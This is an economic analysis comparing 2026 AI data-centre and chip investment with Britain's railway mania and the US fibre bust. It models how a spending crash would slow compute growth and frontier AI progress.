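This matches the roughly fourfold growth in demand that Odlyzko reports by the end of 2001. Over the same four years, the length of installed fibre rose fivefold, and new equipment that sends many colours of light down one fibre let each fibre carry 100 times as much. Potential capacity therefore rose 500-fold, and the new equipment contributed far more to the glut than the extra fibre did.

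Spending on telecom equipment grew 17% a year from 1995 to 2000. It then fell 24% in 2001, according to The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002). British railway investment fell by a similar 25% in the first year after its peak.

It is harder to say how much fibre sat unused. Deseret News reported that only 5% was active. Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?* explains that such figures mixed up several measures, since some analysts counted unlit fibres, others the empty slots in transmission equipment, and others the average use of working lines. An estimate in Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* put traffic at 5% to 15% of fully equipped backbone capacity. But eWeek reported a study by the consultancy TeleChoice that found 63% of the main routes between the 12 largest US cities were at or near capacity. Network carriers helped with that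 study and had an interest in the result, but both findings could be right if carriers had equipped few of the fibres they had laid.

Unlit fibre also needed more spending before it could carry data. The carrier Qwest said that lighting a fibre cost one to two times as much as laying it (Shread 2001, *Telecom Shakeout, Part II*). Customers often couldn't reach the network. The Seattle Times reported that a few hundred feet of cable from the street to a building could cost $200,000 to install.

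Leases on long-distance telecom routes became 70% cheaper on average in two years, according to TeleGeography research cited by Light Reading. One phone company said the price of a ten-year contract for a line carrying nearly 600 calls had dropped from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million. Use still held up well. Odlyzko found that telecom service revenue kept rising and that the crash was confined to equipment suppliers. Years later, according to Communications of the ACM, much of the fibre from the 1990s was still unconnected, while companies were laying new cable.

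### How AI compares

In February 2026, the asset manager Apollo put that year's hyperscaler capex at about $646 billion, or 2% of US GDP, as Fortune (2026) reported. Forecasts have risen since. Measured against the same GDP, Vanguard's $777 billion is 2.4%, and TrendForce's $957 billion, which includes Chinese companies, is 3.0%. Companies spend some of this abroad. Epoch AI uses a US share of about 70%, which would bring Vanguard's figure to a little under 2% of GDP.

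In March 2026, Van Nieuwerburgh estimated future spending on US data centres by multiplying 200 planned gigawatts by about $41 billion each, which gives $8.2 trillion, or 2.8% of GDP a year. The Brookings version of his estimate is $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.63% a year. He puts American railroad building between 1870 and 1890 at 2.24% of GDP a year, which he says may be too low because it leaves out locomotives and rolling stock. The AI boom is already bigger than the fibre boom was and could outgrow the American railroad boom, but it is well short of the 7.3% that Britain's railway boom reached in 1847.

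| | British railways | US telecom and fibre | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment as a share of GDP | 7.3% in 1847 | 0.8–1.1% a year, 1996–2003 | 2–3% of US GDP in 2026 |
| First-year fall in spending | 25% | 24% | None yet |
| Working life of the main asset | Decades | Decades | 5–6 years for chips |
| Use near the peak | Revenue per mile falling | Small part of the fibre lit | Chips scarce, rents rising |

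The closest similarity is in how much planned construction is never finished. Parliament authorised about 9,400 miles of railway between 1844 and 1847, but by 1851 companies had added only about half that much to the network. In Van Nieuwerburgh's model, developers finish 183 gigawatts of additional US data centres by 2032 and 117 gigawatts later, and never finish another 227, or 43% of the total. Announcements are therefore a poor guide to future compute even if nothing goes wrong.

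Another similarity is reliance on outside money. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, in *Financing the AI boom* (2026), expect AI companies to pay for more of their investment with debt and less with their own cash flow. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026), argue that the five largest US technology companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their spending.

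Present demand looks quite different from demand in past busts, when companies built ahead of paying customers. Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. In Britain, by contrast, railway revenue rose 38% between 1845 and 1847 while the network grew 62%, so the shortfall was visible in the accounts well before building slowed. AI companies could still overbuild, because revenue has to grow 64% a year, or about 2.7-fold in all, to cover the data centres they have committed to for the next two years.

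The shortage of 2026 doesn't rule out overbuilding by 2028. Internet traffic grew 100-fold in 1995 and 1996, which strained capacity, and people made their worst forecasts by assuming that growth would continue. Demand for AI output has recently been growing about tenfold a year, and a planner who assumed four more years of that would be repeating the mistake.

Railway track and optical fibre lasted long enough for demand to catch up, but AI chips won't. A railway that disappointed its owners in 1848 was earning more per mile by 1856 than the older network had in 1845. A chip bought in 2026 will probably be out of use by 2032. Only the buildings and power connections, about a third of the cost of an AI site, would leave a lasting benefit. According to a summary by the investment firm Marcuard Family Office, the economist Ricardo Caballero argues in a 2026 paper that equipment from a boom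 can stay productive after prices collapse, provided that companies build enough of it first. For AI, companies would also have to find a use for the equipment quickly.

Surplus chips would be much easier to use than surplus fibre, though. Lighting a fibre cost at least as much as laying it. An installed chip needs little more than electricity and maintenance, which make up about a tenth of its full yearly cost, so an owner who can't find a better customer should keep renting it out until the rent falls to that level. Chips can also switch from one use to another, while a railway between two small towns can carry only the traffic between them. Chips still waiting for a building or a power connection are more like dark fibre.

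### An illustrative fall

Suppose the world's stock of AI computing power has been tripling every year and is now 60 million H100-equivalents, 40 million of them added this year. Spending on chips then halves and stays flat, while a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year. Buyers add 40 × 0.5 × 1.3, or 26 million, next year, and the stock grows 43%, to 86 million. The year after, they add 33.8 million, and the stock grows 39%, to about 120 million.

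A halving within one year is twice the first-year fall in either historical bust. The table below therefore adds a case with a milder start, in which spending falls by about 25%, 25%, 47% and 24% in successive years, as British railway investment did after 1847. The last column shows the case where spending keeps growing at its recent rate of 70% a year.

| Years after the peak | Halves, then flat | Railway pattern | Keeps growing 70% a year |
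|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 million (+43%) | 99 million (+65%) | 148 million (+147%) |
| 2 | 120 million (+39%) | 137 million (+38%) | 344 million (+132%) |
| 3 | 164 million (+37%) | 164 million (+19%) | 776 million (+126%) |
| 4 | 221 million (+35%) | 189 million (+16%) | 1,730 million (+123%) |

The sudden halving and the slow railway-style decline leave the same stock of chips after three years. From then on, the slow decline leaves fewer chips, because spending never recovers. The stock keeps growing in both cases, but buyers have fewer chips than they would have had if investment had not fallen.

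After two years of the halving path, the stock of compute is where the old growth would have put it after seven to nine months, so compute is about 15 or 16 months behind. If frontier developers' compute grew at the same rate as the world's and software still improved threefold a year, frontier AI would be six to eight months late by then. If software progress instead slowed in proportion to compute, as in the rule Whitfill and colleagues apply to time horizons, frontier AI would be 15 or 16 months late. The gap keeps widening while spending stays flat.

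This arithmetic leaves out several things, including the retirement of old chips. That hardly matters at first because most of the stock is new. But if chips last five and a half years, the 40 million from the peak year all retire in about the sixth year, and the stock then grows about 20% instead of 33%. If the yearly gain per dollar also dropped from 30% to 15%, growth in the first two years would be 38% and 32%.

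Rents for compute would probably fall too. If they dropped 70%, as long-distance leases did, a developer with an unchanged budget could rent more than three times as much on new contracts. But few developers would keep their budgets unchanged in a crash, and those that signed long contracts during the shortage would go on paying the old prices.

Leading developers could also take chips from other users. Five of them had about 38% of the world's working chips at the end of 2025, or about 23 million of 60 million. To triple their compute in the first year of the halving path, they would need 68 million of the 86 million chips available, or 80%. In the second year they would need 205 million, but only 120 million would exist. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had 18% between them, could keep tripling for two years if they ended up with about 80% of all chips. Outbidding other users could therefore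 keep leaders' compute tripling for at most a year or two after a crash of this size, and only if they had the money.

Final training runs could keep growing for longer, because they use so little of the world's compute. One leading developer's runs take 0.5% to 0.75% of it, or 300,000 to 450,000 of 60 million chips. If the runs grew fivefold a year for two more years, they would need 7.5 to 11 million chips. A developer with a tenth of the world's stock would have 12 million by then, so at the upper end the runs would leave it almost nothing for experiments or customers.

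### Would a crash slow AI more than it slowed the internet?

After the fibre bust, internet use kept growing on the capacity that companies had already built. A commenter on an essay by Todd about a possible AI stock crash argued that a crash would do more harm to AI progress. In the commenter's view, AI improves because compute and algorithms grow exponentially, which depends on investment growing and more people joining the field every year. A crash would interrupt the growth in investment and probably the growth in staff. Most technologies don't depend on money in this way, the commenter said, giving the example of the iPhone, because Apple held more than $250 billion in cash in 2017 and had no good way to invest it.

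The argument is strong. A glut of fibre let traffic double every year for years without new cable, whereas a developer that trains ever larger models quickly uses up any surplus of chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions forecasts that the compute for the largest training runs could grow 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits on energy, chips or data, which is equivalent to three years of fivefold annual growth. On the halving path, the world's stock of chips grows only 2.7-fold in three years, so a single developer's runs would need between a quarter and a third of that stock to keep up. A crash would make the forecast growth very unlikely.

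Todd agreed that AI would slow a lot if investment in compute fell significantly and stayed down, but doubted that a stock market crash would cause such a fall. Hyperscalers earn revenue that doesn't rise and fall with the economy, so they could keep building. Railway investment more than tripled after share prices peaked in 1845, which fits his claim about crashes. But Todd added that his argument seemed weaker than when he first wrote the essay. Hyperscalers now spend far more relative to their revenue and fund a larger share of that spending with debt.

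His other reply was that past spending will already produce much of the coming growth in compute. If companies cut capital spending today, the effects might not appear for a couple of years, and new advances might have revived investment by then. This persuaded the commenter that a spiral of falling investment and stalling capability was less likely.

A couple of years may be too long for chips, though. Railway companies had half-built lines and obligations to landowners, and they increased their mileage by 68% in the three years after spending peaked. AI chips take most of a year to go from factory to working server, and Warren and Gildea point out that buyers can still cancel undelivered chips. Buildings and power projects take longer, but they can't train models without chips. A cut in chip orders would probably begin to affect new models after a year to 18 months, including a few months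 for the training run. That still leaves time for a recovery, although railway investment stayed low for more than a decade after the mania of the 1840s.

Software progress is the other main reason to expect a milder slowdown. Suppose compute for the largest training runs had been growing fivefold a year and now grows 1.4-fold, while software keeps improving at its old rate. If that rate is twofold a year, the low end of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the wait for any given capability becomes 2.2 times as long. If it is sixfold, the high end, the wait becomes 1.6 times as long. If software progress instead slows in proportion to compute growth, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model, the wait becomes almost five times as long.

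A crash would have different effects depending on whether customers or lenders caused it. If customers lost interest, the chips that had been serving them would become available for other work. About half of OpenAI's compute was serving users at the end of 2025. If half of that work disappeared and OpenAI kept the chips for R&D, its R&D compute would rise by 50%, which is about three and a half months of growth at a rate of fourfold a year. Some of those chips could run AI systems that do research, so a shortage of new staff would matter less than it did in earlier busts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers are getting better at training models across several data centres at once, which would let them use surplus chips in different places. But a company that loses as much money as OpenAI did in 2025 might not be able to pay for the chips it already rents.

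If lenders pulled back while customers still wanted more compute, there would be no surplus. Rents would stay high, and developers would earn good revenue from each chip but get few new ones. They could grow only by taking compute from each other, from other users or from their own customers. This seems the more likely kind of crash as long as revenue exceeds the yearly cost of the data centres in service.

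Neither kind would affect every developer equally. In the fibre bust, established carriers usually had fuller networks than newcomers, and several of the newcomers went bankrupt. Google and Meta can pay for research out of advertising revenue, while OpenAI still depends on outside investors. If an independent developer failed, a richer company could hire its staff and take over its chips, so frontier AI would probably be delayed less than that developer's own plans.

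A crash in 2029 would also hurt the leaders more than a crash in 2027, because by 2029 they may have few other users left to outbid.
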